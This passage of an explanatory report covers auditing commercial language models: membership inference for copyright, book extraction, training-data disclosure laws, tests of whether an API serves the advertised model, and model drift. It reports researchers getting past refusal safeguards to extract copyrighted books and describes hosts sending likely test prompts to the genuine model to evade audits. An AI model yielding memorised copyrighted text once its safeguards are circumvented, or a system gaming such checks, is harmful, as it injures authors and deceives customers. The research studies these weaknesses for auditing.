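| GPT-5-Chat | 67.3% | 12% | 60% | 93% |
| At the average rate | 42.0% | 8% | 48% | 89% |

The publisher won't know which column applies, since that is part of what it wants to find out.

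These figures are probably too favorable, because the test set has the same problem as WikiMIA. In *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, Yi and Li (2026) built it from Wikipedia, using events from 2015 and 2016 for the inside texts and events from March to September 2025 for the outside texts. A sentence about 2016 is easier for a model trained in 2024 to complete than one about 2025, even if the model never saw that exact sentence. The snippets placed in front may add to the problem, since a text from 2016 could be easier to predict after other texts from the same period. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences between inside and outside texts in most of the newer test sets it examines, including the 2024 version on which Yi and Li modeled theirs.

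An outsider would also struggle to find snippets that were definitely in the training data. On the open model Pythia-6.9B, the test's AUC was 0.85 when correctly labeled snippets came before the one being tested. It fell to 0.49, no better than guessing, when Niu and colleagues swapped three of the seven snippets in each group. With AI-written snippets in place of real ones, it was 0.75. Each 32-word snippet took about a thousand requests, but the whole test cost only $78 to $267 per model.

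### What one exposure leaves behind

The problem of dates disappears if researchers choose what goes into the data. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, did this with OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data and training recipe. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of its training, adding one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The institute's own run used the same data in the same order without these additions, so the model it produced could serve as the ideal comparison.

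The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. A single insertion into the training data made a document's tokens about 2% more probable on average, relative to its partner's. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of the pairs, so training clearly left a trace. But the gains varied so much between documents that, at a 1% false positive rate, the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones. Without a comparison model, none of the methods identified more than 1.6%.

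The test caught 6% of research papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. The figures for repeated insertion are rough because each is based on only about 100 pairs. A novel that appears on many websites should therefore be easier to detect than one that appears once.

A collection is also easier to detect than a single document, because the random variation averages out. Detecting training in about 80% of attempts took 13 matched pairs with the ideal comparison model and 87 with an earlier published version of the model. A newspaper with thousands of articles therefore has a better chance of detecting training on its work than the author of one story, as long as it also has similar articles that the developer couldn't have used.

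The experiment involved only a small model, but tests on larger ones have not done much better. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using texts from inside and outside the training data that were matched on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. The best methods reached an average AUC of 0.68. Results improved up to 13 billion parameters and then leveled off. Deliberately mismatching the texts shifted AUCs by up to 0.42, more than the gap between guessing (0.5) and the best result. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest known methods, which required training many comparison models, and the AUC still stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

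### Why a court might not accept the result

A judge would want to know how often a test wrongly indicates that a developer trained a model on the disputed text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that nobody can establish this rate for a commercial model. The direct way would be to train the same model many times without the text and count how often the test still came out positive. Outsiders don't have the data or the training recipe, and the training would cost far too much.

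To test whether a model was trained on a book, its author might compare how the model responds to the published text and to unpublished drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues object that reviews and fan sites quote the published version, so a model could learn from those without ever training on the book.

The OLMo experiment strengthens this objection. Most of the tokens that Banaei and colleagues inserted came from arXiv, a site for research papers. Other arXiv papers, which they had not inserted, also became more predictable. Their average log-probability per token rose by 0.042, while the extra gain from inserting a particular paper was only 0.023. A novelist who compared her book's score between two models could mistake training on similar novels for training on hers.

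A developer could also weaken the evidence by paraphrasing texts before training on them. According to *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026), existing tests depend mostly on exact wording, so they are less reliable when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.

Authors can avoid the problem by preparing before they publish. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article and later compare the probability the model assigns to that number with the probabilities it assigns to others the site might have drawn. If the model wasn't trained on the real number, the chance that it would rank first among 1,000 numbers equally likely to have been drawn is at most 1 in 1,000. This test doesn't require retraining the model. However, it doesn't help with books already in circulation, and a developer could defeat it by removing such numbers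 from the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues also accept two other kinds of evidence: watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text, and long passages recovered from the model.

### Recovering text from the model

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorized a text if its weights store the text in some form. Extraction means getting the model to produce it. The usual minimum for claiming extraction is a match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches may be common phrases. The prompt also mustn't contain the text, because a chatbot that repeats the first line of a novel may only be copying it from the question.

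*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), by Nasr and colleagues, reported the first large-scale extraction of training data from a commercial chatbot. They found an unusual kind of prompt that made ChatGPT abandon its conversational style and sometimes produce passages from its training data. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), it did so 150 times as often as in normal use. OpenAI hadn't published the data, so the researchers checked the output for exact matches of at least 50 tokens with a large collection of text that developers were likely to have used. The longest match was slightly more than 4,000 characters.

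Whole books followed. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and kept asking it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers had got around their safeguards. Only nearly word-for-word passages of at least 100 words counted. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

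| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The table is not a ranking, because the settings differed between models. The book is also not typical. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose titles that an open Llama model was already known to have memorized, yet most of their attempts recovered 10% of the text or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, produced nearly all of four books, two of which are still under copyright in the United States.

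If a model reproduces a long passage from a novel word for word, that is strong evidence that the passage was in its training data. Even if a model that had never seen the novel could guess each next word correctly half the time, which is generous, it would get 100 words in a row right only about once in 10³⁰ attempts. This test requires no comparison model or set of outside texts. It doesn't show where the developer got the passage, which could have come from a copy of the book or from a website that quoted it.

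With five words, the same guess succeeds once in 32 attempts. This is central to a dispute about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which fine-tuned (further trained) three models on books by particular authors, then had them write passages from plot summaries of other books. The paper reported that a fine-tuned model could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper objects that this figure counts matches of only five words, pooled from 100 outputs for every excerpt. Together, those outputs contain about 100 times as much text as the book. The summaries may also have revealed some of the wording, and the paper has no control experiment to show how many matches would occur anyway.

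Cooper's objection is sound, although Cooper helped write the rival study of books and so has a stake in how researchers measure extraction. Cooper also accepts that the longest passages, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. The objection casts doubt on the percentages, but not on the evidence that these models had trained on at least some of the books.

### Why a failed attempt shows little

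Ahmed and colleagues tested a novel published on July 31, 2025, months after the training data of all four models ended, so it was almost certainly not in that data. As expected, they couldn't get any of the models to continue it. They also failed with all four models on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that may well have been in the training data, since it appears in Books3, a common training dataset.

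A model may refuse to recite text that it has memorized. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but starting from later chapters can produce other memorized text. Cooper describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's API and then recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles, because the fine-tuning had weakened the learned behavior that normally kept the model from reciting them. A provider can also filter the output, which changes what customers see but not what the model has stored.

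In other cases, the model can't recite a text it trained on because it retained too little of it. In the OLMo experiment, documents inserted early in the training stage had lost at least 79% of their measured effect by the end. If the novelist's attempts fail, neither she nor the company can conclude from this that her book was left out.

### The overall mix and what developers must disclose

Recovered passages are a poor guide to the overall mix of training data, because models memorize text that appears many times in their training data. A famous novel will turn up far more often than its share of the data would suggest, and millions of ordinary web pages may never turn up.

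A model's probabilities contain some information about the mix of text it was trained on. In the OLMo experiment, about 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, and the probabilities of arXiv papers shifted the most. Those of Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange shifted much less. But the sizes of the shifts didn't match the amounts of text inserted. Edited Wikipedia pages made up more of the inserted text than ordinary ones, yet their probabilities shifted less. Getting even this rough information required log-probabilities and a nearly identical model for comparison, and customers of commercial APIs have neither.

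When a developer publishes its training data, outsiders can check directly whether a text is in it. Shi and colleagues indexed everything the OLMo 2 models had trained on, so they could look up how many of a candidate text's 13-token sequences appeared in the data. Developers of commercial models don't offer such a search, so outsiders depend on the summaries that the law requires.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. This rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. They must list their main data collections and, for text gathered from the web, the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies can give a shorter list. A novelist's website that isn't listed may still have been used for training,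 because developers don't have to name the remaining domains.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind a generative AI system. Developers have to state the sources or owners of the data, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, whether they bought or licensed it, and when they collected it. They also have to give the number of data points, which can be a general range. Neither law gives an author the right to search the data for a particular book.

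Outsiders can sometimes show that a developer's summary of its training data is wrong. If a developer stated that it had used no copyrighted books and its model then reproduced 6,000 words of a recent novel, that would be strong evidence that the statement was false. But a summary that mentions copyrighted text from the public web is compatible with almost anything outsiders might extract. They also can't check the stated quantities or confirm that a developer left out a dataset it says it didn't use. An auditor with access to the training data could check both by searching it, as Shi and colleagues searched OLMo's.

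## Testing whether the advertised model is the one that answers

Customers may want to check that an API is running the model they are paying for. The model name in the reply doesn't prove this, so researchers compare the API's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. This can reveal a crude substitution for less than a dollar, but subtle or occasional substitutions are much harder to detect.

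### What a host might serve instead

The main reason for a host to substitute a different model is to save money. The weights of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model take up 810 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter. Quantizing them to 8 bits halves that, and the 70-billion-parameter version needs only 140 gigabytes at 16 bits. The cheaper versions usually answer faster too. Other differences from the advertised model are mistakes, such as a sampling setting that the host implemented incorrectly.

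A smaller model knows less and reasons worse than the advertised one. A quantized copy may be almost as good as the original. Cai and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A hidden system prompt can change the tone and format of every answer, and which requests the model refuses, without changing the weights.

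Changes to the input seem to be common. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the token counts reported by 75 endpoints on OpenRouter with the counts expected from each model's official template, the fixed text that surrounds each message. The counts didn't match at 44% of the endpoints. Some of these hosts had added hidden system prompts.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Since the model draws its words at random, comparing single answers shows little. Even when Cai and colleagues ran 100 prompts with the most likely token chosen every time, the answers from commercial hosts never exactly matched those from their own copies of the same models. Hardware and software differ slightly between hosts, which can change a token, and one changed token can alter the rest of the answer.

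*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) describes a two-sample test. The customer sends the same prompts, several times each, to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

The test needs a measure of how similar two texts are, called a string kernel. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both texts have the same token. "Monday before noon" and "Monday after noon" match in two positions out of three, if each word is one token. The test then calculates the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

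MMD² = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

Here *k* is the kernel, *y* and *y*′ are two answers from the trusted copy, *z* and *z*′ are two answers from the endpoint, and E is the average over all such pairs for the same prompt. If the endpoint runs the same model as the trusted copy, answers match across the two sets as often as within them, so the result is zero.

Suppose a prompt asks for the day a parcel will arrive, and the answers are distributed like this:

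| | Monday | Tuesday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Endpoint running another model | 50% | 20% | 30% |

Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. Two answers from the endpoint match with probability 0.38, and an answer from the trusted copy matches one from the endpoint with probability 0.42. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.54 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.42 = 0.08.

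With a limited number of answers, the discrepancy will rarely be exactly zero, even for an honest host. To see how large it can get by chance, the customer pools all the answers, randomly splits them into two new groups and recalculates the discrepancy. After 1,000 shuffles, the customer flags the endpoint if the original discrepancy is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones. This permutation test has a false positive rate of 5%.

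Gao and colleagues first tried the test on open models they had altered themselves. They gave the models 25 snippets of Wikipedia to continue and collected an average of ten answers per snippet. The test's median power, the share of attempts in which it detected an alteration, was 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and a watermark.

Those tests compared tokens. An outsider who gets only text has to compare it character by character, which is less sensitive. With Llama-3.1-8B as the advertised model, the results were:

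| What ran instead | Power |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, OLMo 7B or Llama-3 70B | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B | 76% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% |
| The same model, quantized to 4 bits | 100% |
| The same model with a watermark | 32% |
| The same model, quantized to 8 bits | 7% |

The test flags the 8-bit copy at a rate barely above the 5% at which it would flag the genuine model by mistake. A host could halve the memory it needs by serving that copy, with little risk of detection.

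### The audit of commercial Llama endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, covering four Llama models. They compared each endpoint with trusted copies running Meta's published weights. An endpoint passed if it matched either the full-precision weights or a 16-bit version, and they lowered the false positive rate to 1%. Each test cost at most $0.93.

The researchers flagged 11 endpoints: all four at Perplexity, three of four at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. The endpoints at Azure, Deepinfra, Together AI and Anyscale passed. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that the company didn't see the results before publication.

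A host can be flagged even if it ran the right model. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, but its answers to the same prompt were also unusually alike. A host that ran the right model at a lower temperature than requested would produce the same pattern. A pass is also weak evidence against quantization. Together AI, one of only two companies that disclosed changes likely to affect the answers, disclosed that it used quantization, yet it passed every test.

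### How a host can avoid detection

Cai and colleagues studied hosts that try to hide a model substitution. Quantization was hard to detect with any method that used only text. They trained classifiers on 10,000 answers per model version to distinguish each of four models from its 8-bit copy, and the classifiers were right 48.7% to 51.7% of the time, about as often as guessing. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy.

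A host can also recognize likely tests, such as well-known benchmark questions or "What model are you?", and send them to the genuine model while sending everything else to a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues describe this as a threat but don't report catching anyone doing it. The customer's best defense is to test with prompts from their own work, which the host has no reason to treat as tests.

Log-probabilities are more sensitive than text to a change of model, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available from software alone. But log-probabilities also vary a little with hardware and software when the model is the same, and they help only if the host returns them and the customer has a reference copy of the model.

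### When the host swaps only some requests

A host can also send most requests to the genuine model and only a share *e* to a substitute. If *P* is the distribution of the genuine model's answers and *R* that of the substitute's, the customer sees the mixture

*Q* = (1 − *e*)*P* + *eR*

The difference from the genuine model is *Q* − *P* = *e*(*R* − *P*), so it is proportional to *e*, and its square is proportional to *e*². In the parcel example, swapping 10% of requests changes the endpoint's answers to 68% Monday, 20% Tuesday and 12% Friday. The squared difference is 0.0008, compared with 0.08 when every request is swapped.

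The discrepancy that arises by chance shrinks only in proportion to the number of answers. To make a signal a hundred times weaker stand out, the customer therefore needs about a hundred times as many answers. If 250 are enough to detect a complete swap, the numbers are roughly:

| Share of requests swapped | Squared discrepancy in the example | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.08 | 250 |
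| 50% | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 0.0032 | 6,250 |
| 10% | 0.0008 | 25,000 |
| 1% | 0.000008 | 2,500,000 |

Cai and colleagues saw this effect when they mixed answers from the larger Llama models with answers from 8-bit copies of those models. With 20% of the answers swapped, the test's power fell to about 5%, which is no better than chance.

The extra answers are affordable, since even a hundred times the cost of the most expensive test by Gao and colleagues would be $93. The bigger problem is that a test sensitive enough to detect a 10% swap will also detect harmless differences between an honest host's software and the customer's.

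Fewer answers are enough if the substitute sometimes gives an answer that the genuine model almost never gives. Suppose the genuine model never answers "Friday" and the substitute does so 30% of the time. If the substitute handles every request, the customer needs nine answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one "Friday". If it handles only 10% of requests, the customer needs about 100 answers, which is 11 times as many, rather than the 100 times as many expected under the general rule.

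Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, look for signs of substitution by asking models for random numbers and strings. They simulated substitution by mixing the answers of pairs drawn from 17 models on OpenRouter. For a typical pair, distinguishing the mixture from the genuine model took about 64 requests when 5% of the answers came from the substitute, and 32 when 10% did. A stricter version of the test used 80 requests and detected substitution 85% of the time when 30% of the answers came from the substitute, with a false positive rate of 1.7%. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 possible pairs because their answers were too similar. Most of the excluded pairs were close relatives, which are also what a provider trying to avoid detection would choose.

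The same method could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same open model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute this to quantization and differences in low-level software. With a sensitive enough test, nearly every host looks different from every other, so the auditor has to decide which differences matter. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to build that decision into the test by adjusting for differences in temperature, then flagging an endpoint only if it gives more unusual answers than a range of legitimate setups would.

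### Fingerprints from one-word answers

When asked for a random number, a language model gives some answers much more often than others, and this pattern can serve as a fingerprint for the model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) found that Qwen3-Max always answered 42 when asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53.

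Bruckner gave 165 models ten tasks of this kind, such as naming a color or flipping a coin, in four languages. Most models answered each prompt 30 times. Collecting the answers cost $34.44, or about 21 cents per model. To compare two fingerprints, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. The median divergence was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models.

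A tester has to choose how large a distance to tolerate. At the threshold where both kinds of error were equally common, the full test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted the same share of impostors. At that rate, someone who checked 1,000 honest endpoints would wrongly accuse about 73 of them. A version with about 120 requests per audit is cheap enough to repeat every day, but its error rate was 10.6%.

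Errors would probably be more frequent in practice, because the two halves came from the same hosts at the same time. When the reference came from a different host, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Bruckner also had to leave out models whose hidden reasoning customers can't turn off, including some of the leading ones.

Among 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model, ten were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The typical distance between different models was 0.463, and only the more extreme cases exceeded it, such as a small Llama model hosted by Cloudflare and Parasail, at 0.716. Bruckner therefore overstates the result in describing the ten pairs as differing more than two different models typically do. Bruckner doesn't accuse any host of fraud and points out that updated weights, permitted quantization or caching could also explain such differences.

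Fingerprints can also suggest where a model came from. The fingerprint of Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was 0.141 from that of an open Qwen model, about the same as the distance between two halves of one model's answers. This suggests that Palmyra X5 is the Qwen model or a close derivative, but a match on one-word answers doesn't prove it.

### When a system prompt looks like another model

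Text comparisons can also wrongly indicate that a host has switched models when it has only added a system prompt. Wang and colleagues took five small open models, left the weights unchanged, and tried each with three system messages: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The test by Gao and colleagues gave false positives in 10 of the 15 cases, including three in which the system message was a single space.

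Wang and colleagues propose an alternative, AgentProv, which tests a model by the tools it chooses. Many models can call outside programs, such as email or calendar tools. The tester might ask the model to schedule a meeting and offer it several calendar tools that do the same job. Models have stable preferences among such tools, and a system prompt is less likely to change which tool a model chooses than how it words an answer. The tester runs 20 such tasks, 50 times each, and compares the choices using the same kind of discrepancy and permutation threshold as before.

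AgentProv gave one false positive in the 15 cases with added system messages. It also told apart the two models in each of the 630 possible pairs of 36 open models. A full test takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar.

Wang and colleagues then tested nine endpoints on OpenRouter that offered open models. The text comparison flagged eight of them and AgentProv flagged two. Five of the nine reported more input tokens than the researchers had sent, which suggests that the hosts had added instructions. Many of the text comparison's flags may therefore have been caused by system prompts. But nobody outside the hosting companies knows what they were running, so AgentProv may have missed real changes that don't affect which tools a model chooses.

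Token counts can help distinguish a hidden system prompt from a substituted model. A hidden prompt adds the same number of tokens to every request. A model with a different tokenizer splits each text in its own way, so the difference in token count varies from text to text. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) uses 30 texts, including Chinese, source code and emoji, to check whether the difference between two endpoints is constant. The check doesn't help if the substitute comes from the same family and uses the same tokenizer.

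AgentProv is also weak against partial swaps. An endpoint sold as GPT-4o passed the test when GPT-4o mini answered half of the requests. One sold as GPT-5.4 passed even when the mini version answered 60%.

### What researchers found at resellers

Some resellers offer well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs if they don't disclose where they get their access. The paper identified 17 shadow APIs used across 187 research papers, whose results may therefore describe a different model from the one named.

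One study tested 24 endpoints at three popular resellers with LLMmap, a tool that identifies models from their answers to a fixed set of questions. Eleven of the 24 (46%) appeared to run a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

In four of the 11 mismatches, the tool identified a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 where the customer had ordered GPT-5 mini. These don't look like attempts to save money, so the tool may have confused closely related models. When the researchers tested it on six endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutes, but the test covered only three kinds of substitution.

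Fingerprinting also failed to flag a large drop in accuracy. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own API, while the model sold under that name scored about 37% at all three resellers. The fingerprinting tool identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. Either the tool failed to detect a substitute, or the resellers ran the right model in a way that made its answers much less accurate.

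In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, at 20 resellers. They built on *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by testing them on facts at the edge of their knowledge. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly through the official API but that at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times.

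Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the link with price is plausible but not established. The official API got all of the Claude questions right, while the worst reseller got 41%.

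Even a gap that large doesn't identify the model. In an early trial, Claude's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 after the researchers removed an instruction about refusing, so instructions alone may change scores a lot. Another reseller scored lower than the official API partly because it refused 29 of 135 harmless questions, while the official API refused one.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of reseller and model gained or lost a flag. One reseller that charged the official price had passed the first test for GPT-6 Astra. In the second round, it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and sometimes answered the same question correctly. A customer would see this mix if the reseller had begun to send some requests to an older model.

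A clean result is less informative, because the test can miss substitutions. In simulations where a quarter of requests went to a substitute model, the test always detected Claude Haiku 4.5 replacing Claude Opus 5, but it detected GPT-6 Luna replacing GPT-6 Astra only 4% of the time. These figures are probably too favorable, because the researchers had used the same substitutes to choose the test questions.

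### Without a public copy to compare

Gao and colleagues could test Llama endpoints against the weights Meta published. Outsiders have no such reference for a closed model like Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. They can only compare an endpoint's answers with its earlier ones to see whether something has changed, or compare two hosts to see whether their answers differ.

The studies of resellers used the developer's own API as the standard, which is reasonable for finding out whether a reseller passes on what the developer sells. Wang and colleagues, for example, bought access to nine OpenAI models through OpenRouter and found no difference from OpenAI's API for any of them. But if OpenAI had been serving quantized versions through its own API, OpenRouter's customers would have received them too, and the comparison would still have found no difference.

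If two hosts' models behave differently, comparing them can't show which host is serving the advertised model. Bruckner measured a distance of 0.392 between GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI. One might have been running an older version, or both might have changed the model in different ways. If, from the first day, a developer served a cheaper version than the one it described, a comparison over time would find no change. Developers also replace and reroute models openly, so a change isn't necessarily a sign of deception.

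### What would prove which model answered

Stronger evidence requires help from the developer or the host. The simplest form of help is a test suite that a developer publishes for companies hosting its open models. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) mentions one, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which checks how other companies run Moonshot's Kimi models. Running the suite costs only the price of the requests, and the developer can set sensible limits for what counts as a fault because it knows how its model should behave. But the suite tests only behavior, and the customer has to trust that the host treats these requests like any others. A dishonest host could recognize the published test questions and send them to a genuine copy of the model.

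Attestation provides evidence about the weights themselves. The host runs the model on secure hardware, which prevents the host's staff from altering the program while it runs. The chip computes a digest of the software, a short number that changes if one bit of the software changes, and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the digest with the expected one. The reply also has to be tied to the attested machine, or the host could show a valid signed digest from one server and answer from another.

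Attestation can work even if the weights are secret. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a design in which public server software computes a digest of the weights it loads. Outsiders can read the code, so they can trust the digest without seeing the weights. A quantized copy would have a different digest, so attestation catches the substitution that text comparisons are worst at detecting. But a digest is of little use until someone vouches for which model it belongs to. If the developer publishes the digest, customers of other hosts can check that they are getting the same weights. If an auditor has tested the weights, customers can check that the tested version is still in use.

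The secure mode slows the model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 requests at once, the secure mode reduced the number of tokens produced per second by 3% and lengthened the wait for the first token by 16%. With a single request, it reduced tokens per second by 15% and lengthened the wait by 9%.

The customer now has to trust the chip maker instead of the host. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), that includes trusting the maker's keys, firmware and protection against side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signs such as timing. The method works only on particular chips, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

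Microsoft's Azure offers a service of this kind. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that it publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt, which outsiders can verify. Anthropic has published a technical design for running its models on secure hardware, but the design alone doesn't give customers a statement they can check. The ordinary reseller APIs that Wu and colleagues tested did not support attestation.

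Cryptographic proofs don't require the customer to trust a chip maker. The host first publishes a commitment, a number that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each reply, it sends a proof that those weights produced the reply, which the customer can check without having the weights. A signed receipt would take much less computation, but *FlashProve-Next* points out that it is only a statement by the host, whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

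Proving that a particular model produced a reply takes a lot of computing. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that needed 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model. Proofs have since become practical for language models in research, but they still take too much computing for a commercial API. FlashProve, which *FlashProve-Next* describes as the most efficient full system, needs about 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary server with eight H100 chips takes to read the prompt. It also proves the output of a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers or fixed decimals, while commercial hosts use floating-point formats, which round differently. On long texts, an honest host's reply may therefore differ from the one it has to prove.

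Methods that need less computation give up some certainty. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds less than 1% to the host's computing time for Llama 2. It reports up to 48% better resistance to tailored attacks than the best earlier method that needed a powerful chip on the customer's side, but this does not guarantee that every attack will fail. Even a perfect proof would show only that the committed weights produced the reply. For a closed model, the customer would still have to take the developer's word that those weights belong to the advertised model.

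## Building on a model that can change

A customer who could prove which model answered today still wouldn't know which one will answer next month. A shop that uses a model to sort complaints may have fitted its instructions and software to that model's behavior, and a new model may behave differently. Researchers have a similar problem because they can't repeat a study once the provider withdraws the model they used.

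### Snapshots, aliases and retirement dates

A snapshot is a dated version of a model that the provider says will not change. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version at any time. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's customers could request GPT-4 through the alias gpt-4 or through the snapshots gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613, named for their dates, March 14 and June 13.

The models behind some aliases change often. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists eleven models that the Chinese developer served under the name deepseek-chat between May 2024 and April 2026. Two of the changes came a week apart, so a study that ran from September 15 to October 5, 2025 would have queried three models under one name. The models behind names with a version number changed too.

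| Date | Name in the request | What changed behind it |
|---|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | deepseek-chat | V3.1 gave way to V3.1-Terminus |
| September 29, 2025 | deepseek-chat | V3.1-Terminus gave way to V3.2-Exp |
| July 31, 2026 | deepseek-v4-flash | A retrained model of the same size replaced the preview |
| August 13, 2026 | deepseek-v4-pro | The final release replaced the preview |
| September 10, 2026 | deepseek-v4-flash | V4.1 Flash, with a new architecture, took over the name |
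| October 17, 2026 | deepseek-flash | An updated V4.1 Flash replaced the September version |

In DeepSeek's own benchmarks, the October update raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 31.2 to 42.3 and made its answers shorter. Most customers would welcome both changes, but shorter answers could still break a program that expects a full explanation.

Snapshots are also retired eventually. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* already lists it as a legacy model, with retirement "not sooner than June 9, 2027". Someone who started building on it in December 2026 can count on only six months of availability. Access can also be interrupted during that time. When the education company DeepLearning.AI published *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic had withdrawn the model, which it later restored.

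Moving to a successor model can take more than changing the model name in the request. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Migration* (2026), four kinds of request that Claude Opus 5 accepted return an error on Opus 5.5, including requests that turn reasoning off or force the model to use a tool. Four other changes affect the output without causing an error, so customers are more likely to miss them.

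### Drift in ability and drift in format

The best-known study of drift, meaning change in a model's behavior over time, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They gave the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 the same tasks. In the first version of the study, accuracy on questions about whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

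Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had measured behavior rather than ability. Every number in the first version of its prime-number test was prime. The March snapshot nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June snapshot nearly always answered that it wasn't, so a test with only composite numbers would have shown an equally large improvement. The June snapshot had also begun to put formatting marks around its code so that it would display neatly in a chat window. The coding test ran the whole reply as a program, including the marks, and counted the resulting error as a failure.

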